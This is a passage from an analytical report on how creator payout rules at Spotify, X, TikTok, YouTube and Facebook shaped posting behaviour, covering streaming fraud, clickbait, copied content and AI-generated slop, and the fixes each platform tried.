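Ordinary songs have become shorter too, though by much less. The journalist Dan Kopf calculated in 2019 that the average song on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, had fallen from 3 minutes 50 seconds in 2013 to about 3 minutes 30 seconds in 2018. That change produces about 9% more plays per hour if people listen for a fixed time, but no extra plays if they choose a song a certain number of times.

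Pay is only one possible explanation. Streaming also lets listeners skip songs easily, and hip-hop's growing share of the chart changed the mix of styles. All three changes affected the whole industry at once, so there is no unaffected group of musicians for comparison.

The evidence suggests that song introductions shortened more because of listeners' habits than because of Spotify's payment rule. The musicologist Hubert Léveillé Gauvin measured 303 American top-ten singles from 1986 to 2015 and found that the average introduction shrank from more than 20 seconds to about 5. Spotify reached the United States only in 2011, so its 30-second rule can't account for most of that decline. Gauvin attributes the trend to growing competition for attention. The payment rule may have reinforced it, since a play skipped after 20 seconds earns the musician nothing, but a musician who cared only about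 being heard would have the same reason to start singing sooner.

The effect of pay is much clearer for recordings with no natural length. Rain sounds the same in a 31-second track as in an hour-long one. Spotify has said that some suppliers cut noise recordings down to about 30 seconds and lined them up in playlists, so track lengths bunched just past the payment threshold for no musical reason. Kerkhof found a similar contrast on YouTube, where music channels barely responded to the ten-minute rule but formats that were easier to stretch did.

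In November 2023, Spotify announced three changes that would take effect in 2024. Noise tracks would have to last at least two minutes to earn anything, and each play would be worth a fraction of a music play. The longer minimum alone cuts the number of paid plays in an hour of rain sounds from at most 116 to at most 30. Spotify would also charge labels and distributors for tracks with flagrant artificial streaming. A track would also need at least 1,000 plays in the previous twelve months to earn royalties from the pool.

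Spotify justified the 1,000-play minimum by saying that tracks below it earned an average of three cents a month, which often never reached the artist because distributors set a minimum for withdrawals. That money now goes to tracks above the play minimum. A musician with 900 plays loses a few dollars a year, so the rule gives them little reason to cheat. It matters more to someone with a very large catalogue of tracks that hardly anyone plays.

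American prosecutors described such a catalogue in September 2024, when they charged a North Carolina musician with fraud. They alleged that he had used bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs on several services, and had collected more than $10 million in royalties over seven years. By his own estimate at one point, 1,040 accounts each played about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 plays a day altogether. Spreading the plays over so many songs kept any one track from looking suspicious. With 200,000 songs, each would have had about 1,200 plays a year, enough to pass Spotify's later minimum. With 300,000, each would have fallen short. This kind of fraud is therefore still possible under the rule, but it has to concentrate its plays on fewer songs. A Danish court had convicted a man of streaming fraud earlier in 2024.

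Like fake readers on Kindle Unlimited, the accounts were profitable because each could bring in more than its subscription cost. At half a cent per play, 636 plays a day come to about $95 a month, several times the price of a subscription. In 2016, a commenter on Schneier's post proposed dividing each subscriber's fee only among the works that subscriber used, a remedy that would apply to both services. A fake account could then never return more than it had paid in. Hijacked accounts would still be profitable because the thief doesn't pay the fee, and a subscriber who plays rain sounds all night would still send most of their money to whoever recorded the rain.

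## Successive payout formulas at X, 2023 to 2026

Amazon has paid Kindle Unlimited authors by the page since 2015, whereas X, formerly Twitter, has used four payout formulas since July 2023 and added several exclusions. Few companies have fixed a reward so often in public. X hasn't released data on what creators posted under each formula, and there appears to be no quantitative study of how the payments affected replies, misinformation or copied posts. Most of the evidence comes from journalism and company statements.

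### Ads in the replies

In July 2023 X began to share revenue from ads in the replies to a creator's posts, but only for ads that verified users saw. By then anyone could become verified by paying for a subscription, now called Premium. Creators had to subscribe too, and YugaTech reported that they also needed 500 followers and 15 million impressions (appearances of a post on a user's screen) in three months. X later lowered the impressions requirement to 5 million, according to its *Ads Revenue Sharing*.

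Because the ads were among the replies, a post that people enjoyed and scrolled past earned nothing. In October 2023 the X engineer Eric Farraro gave a lack of replies as one reason for disappointing payouts, according to a copy of a Verge report on TechYes (2023). Facebook had similarly given a significant comment 30 times the weight of a like in 2018, though its points brought posts reach rather than money.

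Starting an argument is an easy way to get replies, so the formula gave creators a reason to provoke people. Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, interviewed early earners who were testing how extreme a paid post could be. One of them, AlphaFox78, whose most viewed posts covered subjects such as "white pride" and driving through protesters, complained of "no clear rules". AlphaFox78 wouldn't say how much they earned, and the interviews don't show what these people would have posted without pay. The payments can't be the only reason for provocation on X, because an audit by Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking already favoured angry political tweets in February 2023, five months before the payments began.

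### Withholding pay from corrected posts

On 29 October 2023 Elon Musk, who had bought the company a year earlier, announced that a post would earn nothing if it was corrected through Community Notes. Volunteers write these notes and rate each other's. Musk said the aim was to "maximize the incentive for accuracy over sensationalism" (Hetzner, 2023, *Elon Musk threatens to demonetize X creators who spread verifiable falsehoods*).

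The rule achieves this only if enough false posts get a note. Suppose a sensational false post earns three times as much as an accurate one. If a fraction *p* of the false posts lose their pay, the average false post earns 3(1 − *p*) times as much as an accurate one. False posts therefore remain more profitable on average until *p* reaches two-thirds.

X displays a note only if contributors with opposing political views agree on it. A March 2025 Bloomberg analysis, cited by Social Media Today, found that fewer than 10% of submitted notes ever appeared. The share of false posts that lost their payout could be higher or lower, because one post can attract several notes and some notes are themselves wrong, but it is unlikely to be close to two-thirds.

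### Views by paying users

Advertisers disliked appearing beside hateful posts, and many planned to spend less on X in 2025. Tubefilter's *Advertisers don’t want to give X money, so it’s finding another way* (2024) reports that in October 2024 X began basing payouts on impressions from Premium subscribers instead of ad revenue.

The old formula had included a crude check on quality, since Farraro listed unsuitability for ads among the reasons for low pay. X kept its content standards for paid posts, but posts no longer earned less just because advertisers avoided them.

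The new formula also rewarded views regardless of how creators got them. Akdogan (2026) writes in *X Original Content Rewards*, a guide from a company that sells tools for X users, that creators could earn more from a cutting reply to someone popular than from careful work of their own. Social Media Today reported in April 2026 that reposts could also earn more than original work because X's formula didn't distinguish between them.

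Fewer than 1% of X's users subscribe to Premium, so the tastes of a small minority determine which posts earn money. This minority includes the creators, who must subscribe to earn anything.

### A larger pool and a narrower count

On 16 January 2026 X announced that it had more than doubled the pool it shares among creators, according to PPC Land (2026). It also offered $1 million for the top article. VOI's *X Establishes New Monetization Scheme, Doubles Revenue Sharing Fund for Creators* (2026) reports that X would now count Premium users' views on the Home Timeline, the main feed, instead of impressions in general. People mostly read replies by opening the post above them, so the change removed much of the income from replying to popular accounts.

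The last version of the rules, in X's *Creator Revenue Sharing*, adds that views from subscribers on a more expensive tier could count for more, and that X might weight some formats differently. X didn't publish the weights, so creators couldn't calculate what a post would earn.

X doubled the pool and changed the measure at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. In the earlier example of a creator who divides effort between quality and bait, higher pay increases both. If provocative posts were still an easy way to get Home Timeline views, the larger pool would have encouraged more of them even as the new measure discouraged reply-chasing.

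### War footage and foreign audiences

From 3 March 2026, X suspended creators from payouts for 90 days if they posted AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that AI had made it. A second offence meant permanent suspension. The rule is easy to follow, because a creator can comply by adding a label, but it does not cover real footage from an old war with a false caption, or fake video of an earthquake.

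X planned a broader change later that month, which would have given more weight to views from a creator's local audience. Social Media Today says the aim was to remove the incentive to post about other countries' politics. Roboin Blog (2026) quotes an objection from a user in France who posted in English and had 43% of their audience in the United States. Musk replied that X would "pause moving forward with this until further consideration", and the change didn't take effect as scheduled.

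The objection was good, because a formula that uses only viewers' locations would cut the pay of honest and deceptive creators alike. A French cook who writes recipes in English may have the same mix of viewers as someone in France who pretends to be an American voter. It also matters who complained, since the loudest critics of a repair may be those who profit most from the existing formula. Social Media Today reports that Musk dropped the plan after some of his favourite users complained.

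### Cutting aggregators' pay

In April 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced payout cuts for aggregators, accounts that repost other people's material in bulk. MediaPost's *X Prioritizes Original Content By Cutting Aggregator Payouts* reports that X reduced these accounts' payouts to 60% of the original amount for one payment cycle. NBC News Clone's *X slashes aggregator payouts to boost original creators*, a rewritten copy of an NBC News report, gives the equivalent figure of a 40% reduction. Bier planned a further 20% reduction in the next cycle, which would leave 40% of the original payout if he meant 20 percentage points, or 48% if he meant a fifth of what remained.

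X would separately deduct up to 90% of the impressions on an individual post if it was a repost or material from another network, according to Particle.news' *X Cuts Aggregator Payouts, Tightens Rules to Favor Original Posts*. Bier also promised a permanent deduction for accounts that put "BREAKING" on every post.

Bier said that a flood of stolen reposts and clickbait had "crowded out real creators and hurt new author growth". Because payouts come from a shared pool, each view credited to a copy also lowers everyone else's share. But a deduction may still leave copying profitable. Suppose a photographer's post gets 20,000 paying views and an aggregator's copy, made in a few seconds, gets 1 million. After a 90% deduction, the copy still counts for 100,000 views, five times as many as the original.

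Crediting the views to the photographer would deal with this better. X had begun testing tools to find original authors and pay them part of the revenue. According to TechStory, it went further in mid-2026 and began reassigning impressions on copied videos and memes to their creators. The photographer in the example would then get credit for 1,020,000 views and the aggregator for none. But reassignment depends on identifying the author correctly. If the system credited the earliest copy on X, it would reward the first person to repost a video from TikTok.

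Dominick McGee, a popular creator who posts as Dom Lucre, objected that other people's reposts had helped build his career. Reassignment partly addresses this objection, because authors gain whenever a copy of their work spreads. But it also removes aggregators' financial reason to look for unknown work. A count of copied posts wouldn't show whether fewer newcomers became known as a result.

TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) argues that X was punishing behaviour its own formula had encouraged, while leaving the formula in place. X also hadn't defined clickbait or explained how creators could appeal. Bier promised that X "will never infringe on speech or reach", so the penalties affected only money, and an aggregator who sold advertising privately could continue much as before.

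Over the following months, Bier announced that X had ended revenue sharing with some accounts for reposting other people's material, according to The Desk's *X.com to revamp revenue-sharing program for content creators* (2026). Photographers and video producers had complained that large accounts were profiting from their work. Removing an account from the program is a stronger deterrent than reducing its payout, but someone has to find each account and decide that it should be removed.

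### Paying for judged originality

X ended revenue sharing on 7 September 2026 and opened applications for a replacement, the Original Content Rewards Program, the next day. Allegra Jacchia, who leads X's creator products, said the old programme's incentives had become "misaligned". Jacchia wrote that X "could have kept adding more rules and exceptions" but had decided to start again, according to Ammon News' *X replaces ‘misaligned’ revenue sharing program with Original Content Rewards* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch report.

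The new formula still counts views. X's *Original Content Rewards Program* defines a qualified impression as a Premium user's first view of a post on the Home Timeline, with at least half of the post visible. Paid and fraudulent views don't count. In simplified form, a post's earnings are proportional to *o* × *v*, where *v* is the number of qualified impressions and *o* is 1 if X considers the post original and 0 if it doesn't. X hasn't published the rate per impression or stated in its rules whether creators still share a fixed pool.

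To apply, a creator needs 500 verified followers and 500,000 Home Timeline views from verified users in 90 days, not counting views of replies. The old programme required 5 million impressions of any kind. The new requirement amounts to 5 million total Home Timeline views if a tenth of them come from verified users, and 50 million if a hundredth do.

X counts a post as original if its creator personally wrote, filmed, designed or produced it. Commentary on other people's work qualifies if it adds a real perspective. X excludes exact and slightly changed copies, compilations that add little, and other people's posts from another platform. A list of disqualified material that Social Media Today published in August also includes captions that only describe what happens in a clip. In April, Bier had advised creators to record videos with their own voice-over, so a spoken description of somebody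 else's clip may be the next borderline case.

X reviews each application within three business days and checks members periodically. A rejected applicant gets one appeal and must then wait before reapplying. The wait is 90 days in X's rules but 42 in Akdogan's guide from late November, so X may have shortened it.

X doesn't say whether staff or software makes these decisions. Jacchia promised to keep "improving our models", which suggests that software makes at least some of them. But X hasn't identified a model, published the instructions that reviewers follow or reported how often they make mistakes.

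The error rate matters because even an accurate judge can reject many original posts. Suppose creators submit 1,000 posts, of which 100 are copies, and the judge classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It rejects 95 copies and 45 original posts, so nearly a third of the posts it rejects are original. A stricter judge would catch more copies but would probably also reject more original posts.

Some of the rules are hard to apply even with a perfect judge. X excludes posts that someone "created or posted using automated means". Social Media Today points out that this could cover AI-generated images, although X hasn't said so. Read literally, it could also cover an essay that its author scheduled for the next morning. The Desk expects confusion over satire and opinion, because X allows memes but excludes misleading content. (Matthew Keys, who wrote that report, earns money from X's payouts.)

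X kept the earlier exclusions for posts with Community Notes and for undisclosed AI war footage, although Jacchia spoke of a fresh start. It also bans repeated requests for likes and posts only about maximizing payouts.

No results from the new programme seem to be public yet. In Digiday's *X creates a new revenue model for creators*, published two weeks before the launch, Mustafa Aijaz of the media company SoaR said the case for advertising on X would be stronger if the feed looked different within "the next quarter or two". A researcher with X's records could better assess the programme's effect by comparing creators just above and just below the 500,000-view requirement. That comparison would be less reliable if creators bunched just above the requirement.

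Weibo's payments for corrections are the closest quantitative evidence on paying for approved work. Lin and colleagues estimate that there were 68% more new contributors than expected without pay, with no clear change in quality. But Weibo's staff reviewed the corrections, and it isn't clear that anyone at X examines each post.

### Whether the payments were large enough to matter

TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of discussions from a technology talk show, presents the case that X should never have paid creators. Twitter managed without payouts for 17 years, and on this view its most valuable users want attention, so payment doesn't change what they do. People in the business gave Digiday similar accounts. Mat Micheli, who runs the influencer marketing company Viral Nation, said his creators hadn't talked about X in "multiple years". Jacchia said some creators earn millions of dollars a month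 from X's separate subscription programme, in which fans pay them directly. Those creators have little reason to care about the payout formula.

Posting has also declined since the payments began. X reported 500 million posts a day in 2023, and its parent company SpaceX reported about 350 million in May 2026. Most users were never eligible for payment, so these totals are weak evidence of how eligible users' posting changed.

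The talk-show summary also argues that payouts attract low-quality posts. This is consistent with its claim that they don't influence top users, because some posts cost far more to make than others. If a post earns $2, nobody would spend $200 making a video for that payout, but an account that copies 100 clips a day would take in $200 daily. Zhu and colleagues give the same warning, based on their model of shared pools. If that happened at X, the payments supported the worst work without being large enough to improve the best.

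Some professional creators fall between these extremes. Matt Grandchamp of NowThis Media told Digiday that media companies would probably start posting on X again because the extra income is "passive" and "low lift". X allows people to upload their own videos from other platforms, so the programme could fill the feed with original work that wasn't made for X.

### From counting to judging

Most of X's fixes before September 2026 dealt with one profitable behaviour at a time, and each was followed by another fix. The multitask argument predicts this, because creators who can no longer earn from one kind of bait should switch to the next easiest. But X may also have been slow to notice behaviour that had existed from the start. Counts of reply-chasing, false posts and copying under each formula would help distinguish the two explanations.

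Judging posts lets X act against tricks that nobody thought to list. Its rules allow it to penalize conduct that undermines the programme's purpose, even if they don't mention it. But this makes it harder for creators to know what will earn money. In April one user asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether its account would count as an aggregator. Grok replied that the risk was low, but its answer didn't bind whoever was making the decision. Creators now have a reason to learn what satisfies the judge, whether or not readers want it.

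X's judgment is also narrower than the programme's stated aim of rewarding "original, high-quality content", because it determines only whether a post can earn, and views still determine how much. The table uses invented numbers for three posts to show the quantity X would pay for under three of its formulas.

| What X pays for | Post that starts an argument | Original photo report | Copied clip |
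|---|---|---|---|
| Ads that verified users see in the replies (2023) | 4,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Premium users' Home Timeline views (January 2026) | 15,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 |
| The same views, for original posts only (September 2026) | 15,000 | 12,000 | 0 |

Under the originality requirement, the copied clip earns nothing. The argument meets the requirement because its author wrote it, and it still earns more than the photo report. X wouldn't tell Digiday what kinds of content it hoped to discourage.

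Social Media Today suggests that X may care about originality partly because its posts supply training data for the company's AI models. That would affect what counts as a success. Someone who missed a funny video the first time may be glad to see a copy, but the copy adds almost nothing to a training set.

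## Short video and machine-made content at TikTok, YouTube and Facebook

Aggregators on X copy clips because copying takes almost no effort, and making new clips is becoming nearly as easy. Google has built its video generator, Veo 3, into YouTube Shorts, so a creator can produce a video by typing a description. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand AI slop, argues that the large platforms fund slop through creator payouts while building their own AI tools. Zhu and colleagues' model of shared pools and the earlier example of quality and bait both give reason to expect trouble when production gets this easy.

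### TikTok's four factors

TikTok opened its Creator Fund in 2020 with $200 million for American creators. The fund grew much more slowly than the number of people sharing it. In January 2022 the educational video maker Hank Green reported earning about 2.5 cents per thousand views, or $25 per million. That rate is too low to support someone who spends two days on a video, but it might still make copying fifty clips a day worthwhile.

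The replacement was the Creativity Program, whose one-minute minimum Corso and colleagues studied. It became the Creator Rewards Program in March 2024. According to The Blog Herald's *TikTok’s Creator Rewards Program and YouTube’s new watch-hour wall* (2026), creators need 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the previous 30 days, and the one-minute minimum still applies. TikTok bases the payment on originality, play duration, search value (how well a video matches what people search for) and engagement. A separate reward depends on how long people watch ads.

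TikTok hasn't published the weights. The table gives the abuse that each factor seems designed to prevent, along with a way around it.

| Factor | Abuse it discourages | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | Copied clips | Generating new clips that are all much alike |
| Play duration | Misleading openings that viewers soon abandon | Holding back the answer until the end |
| Search value | Videos on subjects nobody is looking for | Making dozens of answers to one popular search |
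| Engagement | Videos that play while nobody pays attention | Starting an argument |

The way TikTok combines the scores matters as much as the factors. Suppose each of the four scores runs from 0 to 1. A copied clip gets 0.1 for originality and 0.9 for the other three, while an original video gets 0.6 for all four. If TikTok averages the scores, the copy scores higher, at 0.7 to 0.6. If it multiplies them, the original scores higher, at 0.13 to 0.07. Multiplication wouldn't help against a newly generated clip, which might get 0.9 for originality too.

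TikTok said the new formula would reward clear and engaging content "rather than favoring accounts with an excessive amount of videos". The Blog Herald takes this as an admission that the old fund had rewarded volume, and points out that none of the four factors pays a creator just for publishing more. But every qualifying video can earn something, so if a video costs 10 cents to generate and earns 50 cents on average, its maker has a reason to post as many as TikTok will allow.

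TikTok justified the one-minute minimum by saying that users spent half their time on the app watching videos longer than a minute. Corso and colleagues had found that such videos made up only about 1% of American uploads in mid-2023, so a very small part of the catalogue may attract much of the viewing. TikTok's figure is weaker evidence that viewers prefer long videos, because by March 2024 its newer programme had been paying only for those videos for ten months, and the payments probably caused some of the viewing.

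TikTok also reported that total creator revenue had risen by more than 250% in six months compared with the old fund. That figure doesn't show what a typical creator earned, or whether the extra money went to better videos.

### YouTube's Shorts pool and its rule on inauthentic content

YouTube first paid for Shorts from a fund that gave selected creators between $100 and $10,000 a month, depending on views and engagement. The fund excluded clips from films, other people's videos and anything with another platform's watermark (Tubefilter, 2021). YouTube was therefore trying to separate original work from copies before AI video was common.

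The pool replaced the fund in February 2023, with creators keeping 45% of their allocation. Fortune (2023) found goodwill among creators in the first weeks, but also uncertainty about the audio rules and complaints of falling viewership. Zachery Renauldo, who makes *Dungeons & Dragons* videos, told Digiday that income from a Short peaks and then falls, so "you have to keep posting frequently".

YouTube's treatment of music gives creators another odd incentive. A Short with one licensed track sends half of its associated revenue to music partners, and one with two tracks sends two-thirds. This money comes out of the pool for all creators, and the percentage paid to the creator who used the music stays the same. If advertisements bring in £100,000 and nobody uses music, a creator with 1% of the views earns £450. If everyone adds one track, that creator earns £225. No single creator can avoid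 the loss by leaving music out. YouTube defends the arrangement as a way to let people use music without worrying about their pay.

In July 2025 YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" policy "inauthentic content" and specified that this includes repetitive or mass-produced videos. YouTube called the change a "minor update" and said that such content had never been eligible for payment. Some creators had feared a ban on reaction videos, but Engadget's *Never fear, reaction videos are still allowed* explains that YouTube did not change its separate rule on reused material. PPC Land adds that authentic work made with AI tools remained acceptable.

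A year later, in July 2026, YouTube listed the kinds of content that can stop a channel from getting paid, and again said it was clarifying its rules, not changing them (Southern, 2026, *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*). *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* (McClure, 2026) reports that YouTube allows AI-generated videos under specific rules.

Repetition is an imperfect sign of carelessness. A channel that posts a chess puzzle in the same format every morning is repetitive, but its viewers may want that. Someone with a video generator can easily vary the setting, voice and plot of a hundred worthless clips. EMARKETER's *YouTube’s creator partner rules favor scale as Shorts payouts get stricter* describes the real test as whether a person gave the work creative direction. That test fits the purpose better, but a reviewer who sees only the finished video has to guess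 whether the work passes it.

### The thresholds for 2027

From February 2027, new YouTube partners will need 8,000 watch hours in a year or 20 million Shorts views in 90 days, twice the current requirements. Partners who fall below 10 million Shorts views in 90 days will stop earning from Shorts until they pass that number again, but they will still earn from long videos.

Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube announces changes to creator monetization*, reports that YouTube vice president Amjad Hanif said the company wanted creators to earn a meaningful income and not "a few cents for that month". This is a better argument for the entry requirement than for the Shorts floor, since a creator just below the floor would lose far more than a few cents.

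YouTube will check whether creators have met the floor before each month begins. For February's earnings, it will count views over the 90 days ending on 15 January, so the first window opened on 18 October 2026. A creator who falls short will know in advance that their Shorts views in February will earn nothing from the pool, though those views will count towards qualifying in later months. A creator with 9.5 million views on 10 January has five days to gain another 500,000.

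The number of views that each Short needs depends on how many a creator can make.

| Channel | Shorts in 90 days | Average views needed per Short |
|---|---|---|
| Animator who finishes one a week | 13 | 769,000 |
| Creator who posts 16 a month | 48 | 208,000 |
| Automated channel that posts ten a day | 900 | 11,000 |

Digiday's *The winners and losers of YouTube’s view count and monetization overhaul* quotes the animator Jeff Bruno calling the floor an "insane requirement to keep hitting consistently". Luck also matters, since a channel posting three Shorts a week can swing between 4 million and 30 million views from one quarter to the next with no change in its work, according to PPC Land. Someone who posts 900 Shorts has far more chances for a hit to make up for the failures.

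PPC Land also suggests that the floor could discourage channels that produce cheaply but never find much of an audience. It probably would, along with careful creators who have small audiences. It would do little about successful slop. EMARKETER reports that YouTube removed 16 large slop channels, which had 4.7 billion views between them, or nearly 300 million each. Most of them could presumably have met the floor. (EMARKETER dates the policy behind the removals to January 2026, but YouTube's own page dates the wording to July 2025.)

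The entry requirement may be more useful, because it makes being caught more expensive. An operator who loses one channel can open another, but the new one needs 20 million Shorts views before it earns anything. At the rate in YouTube's example, those views would have been worth about £8,100. The penalty is smaller for an operator who keeps several channels in reserve.

The remaining creators may not gain. PPC Land and The Blog Herald both expect the same money to go to fewer people, but under the existing rules, revenue from Shorts by creators who aren't yet eligible never enters the pool. YouTube uses it for music licensing or keeps it. Suppose the pool is £100,000, total views are 100 million, and 30 million of those views belong to channels below the floor. A creator with 1 million views will earn £643 if those channels' revenue stays in the pool, and £450, the same as before, if it is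 removed. YouTube expects to pay creators more in total in 2027, but that could happen in either case.

For channels below the floor, YouTube plans bonuses for shopping links, help with brand deals and extra pay for starting or growing trends. These reward creators for selling things or taking part in trends instead of for holding attention.

### A bigger number under every video

On 24 August 2026 YouTube began counting a view of a long video as soon as the video starts to play, as it had done for Shorts since March 2025. The older method counted a view only after the video had played for an unpublished number of seconds. YouTube still reports the older count to creators as "engaged views" and still uses it to pay for Shorts.

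Suppose a misleading thumbnail gets a million people to start a video, of whom 200,000 stay, and a better video gets 400,000 starts, of whom 300,000 stay. The misleading video would now be far ahead in the public count, but the better one would have more engaged views.

In *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop*, Mendez reports that alarmed creators fear a "deluge" of such videos. YouTube said it made the change to end confusion over metrics. Its general answer to concerns about slop is that its rules already deny payment for mass-produced videos. Digiday similarly argues that bad videos will get few engaged views and probably won't qualify for payment.

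That argument is persuasive about YouTube's own payouts, but most creators' income comes from sponsors, who may look at the public number. Nick Cicero, who runs the analytics company Mondo Metrics, told Digiday that the reported economics could improve overnight "without the underlying audience behavior changing at all". Mustafa Aijaz of SoaR said he would now check creators' full analytics. Unless other buyers do the same, the inflated count will make slop more profitable, even though YouTube itself pays no more for it.

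### Paying for a steady schedule

In October 2026 YouTube began testing a bonus for posting on a regular schedule. Net Influencer's *YouTube Pilots Monthly Shorts Bonus Program Tied To Upload Consistency And Views* (2026) says selected partners in six countries can earn it each month, with more money for views. At least one invitation asked for 16 Shorts a month, according to Social Media Today's *YouTube tests new Shorts incentives* (2026). The extra money depends on engaged views.

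Two weeks earlier, YouTube had announced that it would recommend more original Shorts and fewer reuploads. Oberoi (2026), in *YouTube is cleaning up one of the worst parts of Shorts*, explains that reused clips can still spread if a creator adds commentary, storytelling or substantial editing. Like X's originality requirement, this deals with copying, and a new machine-generated clip isn't a repost.

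YouTube's rules create conflicting incentives. Its content policy discourages mass production, but the floor and the upload bonus both favour people who post a lot. A creator with twelve good ideas a month and a target of sixteen videos has a reason to add four filler videos. Bonuses for growing trends encourage people to make what others are making, while the new ranking is meant to reduce repetition. Joey Gagliardi of G&B Digital Management told Digiday that the floor would create pressure to post more and could affect quality.

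The conflict is less serious while the bonus remains small. YouTube chooses whom to invite, so it can leave out channels that would respond by posting a thousand generated clips. YouTube may also want a steady supply of videos for its own sake, as Boettger and Greer's defence of contradictory rewards suggests. The danger would grow if YouTube opened the bonus to everyone, because only the content policy would prevent automated channels from collecting it. Ordinary creators would also have more reason to use AI for filler videos.

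YouTube could learn a good deal from the pilot by inviting creators at random and asking viewers to rate Shorts from both invited and uninvited creators. It would learn less from counting uploads, because the pilot's design would almost guarantee an increase.

### Facebook's bonuses and the spread of AI images

Facebook's invitation-only performance bonus paid for engagement on photographs and text as well as video. In October 2024 its parent company, Meta, began to merge the bonus with its advertising schemes. Images take seconds to generate and don't need to hold anyone's attention for a minute, so they were a natural first form for slop.

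Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein documented the early spread in *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024). They studied 120 pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One such image got 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. Facebook showed the images to people who didn't follow the pages, and many commenters didn't seem to realize they were artificial.

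DiResta and Goldstein chose pages already posting AI images, so their study can't show how common the images were. It does show that bonuses weren't the only motive, since some pages led visitors to websites full of ads and others tried to scam them.

The evidence on bonuses comes mainly from reporting. In August 2024 Jason Koebler of 404 Media traced many of the images to people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines, who were learning the trade from YouTube videos and guides sold on Telegram. One page owner had apparently earned $431 from a picture of a train made of leaves, more than many Indian workers earn in a month. For New York magazine, Max Read interviewed a Kenyan page owner who asked ChatGPT for ideas for high-engagement pictures of Jesus. These people knew what Facebook was paying for and described their work in those terms. But course sellers have a reason to advertise their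 best results, and a screenshot of one successful image doesn't show how many others earned nothing.

Meta tightened its rules twice in 2025. In April it said that accounts using long, distracting or irrelevant captions would lose payments and reach only their followers. In July it said that accounts that repeatedly reused other people's videos, photographs or text would temporarily lose access to payments, and that Facebook would show all their posts to fewer people. It still allowed commentary and reactions. Meta also reported acting against about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement in the first half of the year.

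Meta's July rule has the same gap as YouTube's, since nobody had posted that train before. The rule could even encourage page owners to generate pictures instead of stealing photographs, because stealing now risks the loss of all payments and generated pictures have no other owner. The multitask argument predicts this kind of switch, but Meta has published no data that would test it.

Meta has also been less hostile to AI content than its rivals. In September 2025 it launched Vibes, a feed of only AI-generated videos. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* calls Meta "dismissive and defensive" about slop, whereas YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made managing it a priority for 2026. Meta's latest changes again concern originality. MediaPost's *YouTube Alters 'Shorts' Algorithm For Originality* (2026) describes YouTube's October change as in line with recent ones at Meta and X.

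### How much slop platforms recommend and what it earns

Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account in 2025 and recorded the first 500 Shorts in its feed. It judged 104 of them (21%) to be AI-generated. It classed 165 (33%) as "brainrot", meaning compulsive and nonsensical videos, whether or not AI had made them. The 33% figure is probably the source of a claim, repeated by PPC Land, that about a third of a new account's Shorts feed is low-quality or AI-made.

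The 500 Shorts weren't independent draws, because a recommender adjusts to what an account has just watched, so the usual margin of error of about 3.6 points doesn't apply to the 21%. One account in one place on one occasion also can't represent everyone's feed. Because the account was new, the result shows what YouTube recommends to someone with no viewing history. A person who has watched gardening videos for ten years may see very little slop. A better study would use many accounts or ask a random sample of users to donate their viewing records.

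Kapwing separately examined the top 100 trending channels in each country and found 278 that posted only slop. They had 63 billion views and, by Kapwing's estimate, earned about $117 million a year. YouTube says it paid creators, artists and media companies more than $100 billion over four years, so those channels would account for less than half a percent of a typical year's payments.

The earnings estimate is shaky because it relies on public view counts and assumed rates, and outsiders can't tell which channels YouTube was paying. At the rate in YouTube's Shorts example, all 63 billion views would have earned about £26 million in total, far less than the estimated $117 million a year. At the usual $3 to $5 per thousand views for an ad break in a long video, $117 million would require 23 billion to 39 billion views a year. The estimate is plausible only if much of the viewing was recent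 and on long videos. On the other hand, the sample leaves out every slop channel too small to trend.

Other counts start from popular or suspicious accounts. The Guardian found that nine of the 100 fastest-growing YouTube channels in July 2025 showed only AI-generated content, but the fastest-growing channels are weak evidence of what appears in the ordinary feed. The research group AI Forensics identified 354 AI-focused TikTok accounts that had published 43,000 posts and drawn 4.5 billion views in about a month. TikTok called the findings unsubstantiated. The average of roughly 105,000 views a post could depend heavily on a few hits, and the count doesn't show how many posts were long enough to earn money.

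*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a study of TikTok and Instagram, uses the term "agentic" for accounts that automate the research, creation and distribution of slop. Because views vary so widely between videos, the operator of such an account can post many variations and wait for a hit. A human creator has to work twice as hard to post twice as many videos, while the operator pays only for more computing.

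### Slop that people dislike and slop that they watch

Counts of AI-made videos don't measure harm to viewers. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* covers satire of authority figures, plausible disinformation, invented history and pictures used as stock images. A viewer has very different reasons to object to a joke about a politician than to a fake photograph of a flood, even if the same software made both.

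Suppose a platform shows three AI-generated clips to 1,000 people each and later asks about them.

| | Garbled history lesson | Fake animal rescue | Comedy about a monkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched past the first few seconds | 150 | 700 | 700 |
| Believed it was real | 20 | 500 | 0 |
| Glad to have watched, once told it was AI-made | 30 | 150 | 550 |

Engaged views are a fairly good proxy in the first case, because most people leave and the clip earns little. They fail with the rescue video, which earns as much as the comedy although most of its audience feels cheated afterwards. A label might help with the rescue video, but it would do nothing for the history lesson and might not bother fans of the monkey.

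The comedy is a success for its viewers by this measure, even if a critic would call it slop. The most viewed slop channel Kapwing found, which is from India, features a monkey and has more than 2 billion views. Some viewers may have watched out of boredom and forgotten it at once, but their views count the same as those of people who laughed. Other creators still have a complaint, because when payments come from a fixed pool, every view the monkey gets lowers theirs. Who should get the money may depend on whether comedy that is cheap to make displaces work that viewers would miss.

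Controls that let people reduce AI content offer some evidence of what they want. Pinterest has introduced filters, and TikTok began testing a similar setting in November 2025. Few people change their settings, so low use wouldn't prove that the rest are satisfied. A platform could learn more by turning the filter on for a random group and counting how many switch it off. Even then, the filter would only remove videos the platform had recognized as AI-made, and AI Forensics found that about half of the content from the TikTok accounts it studied had no label.

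## How creators learn what is rewarded: interviews, surveys and audits

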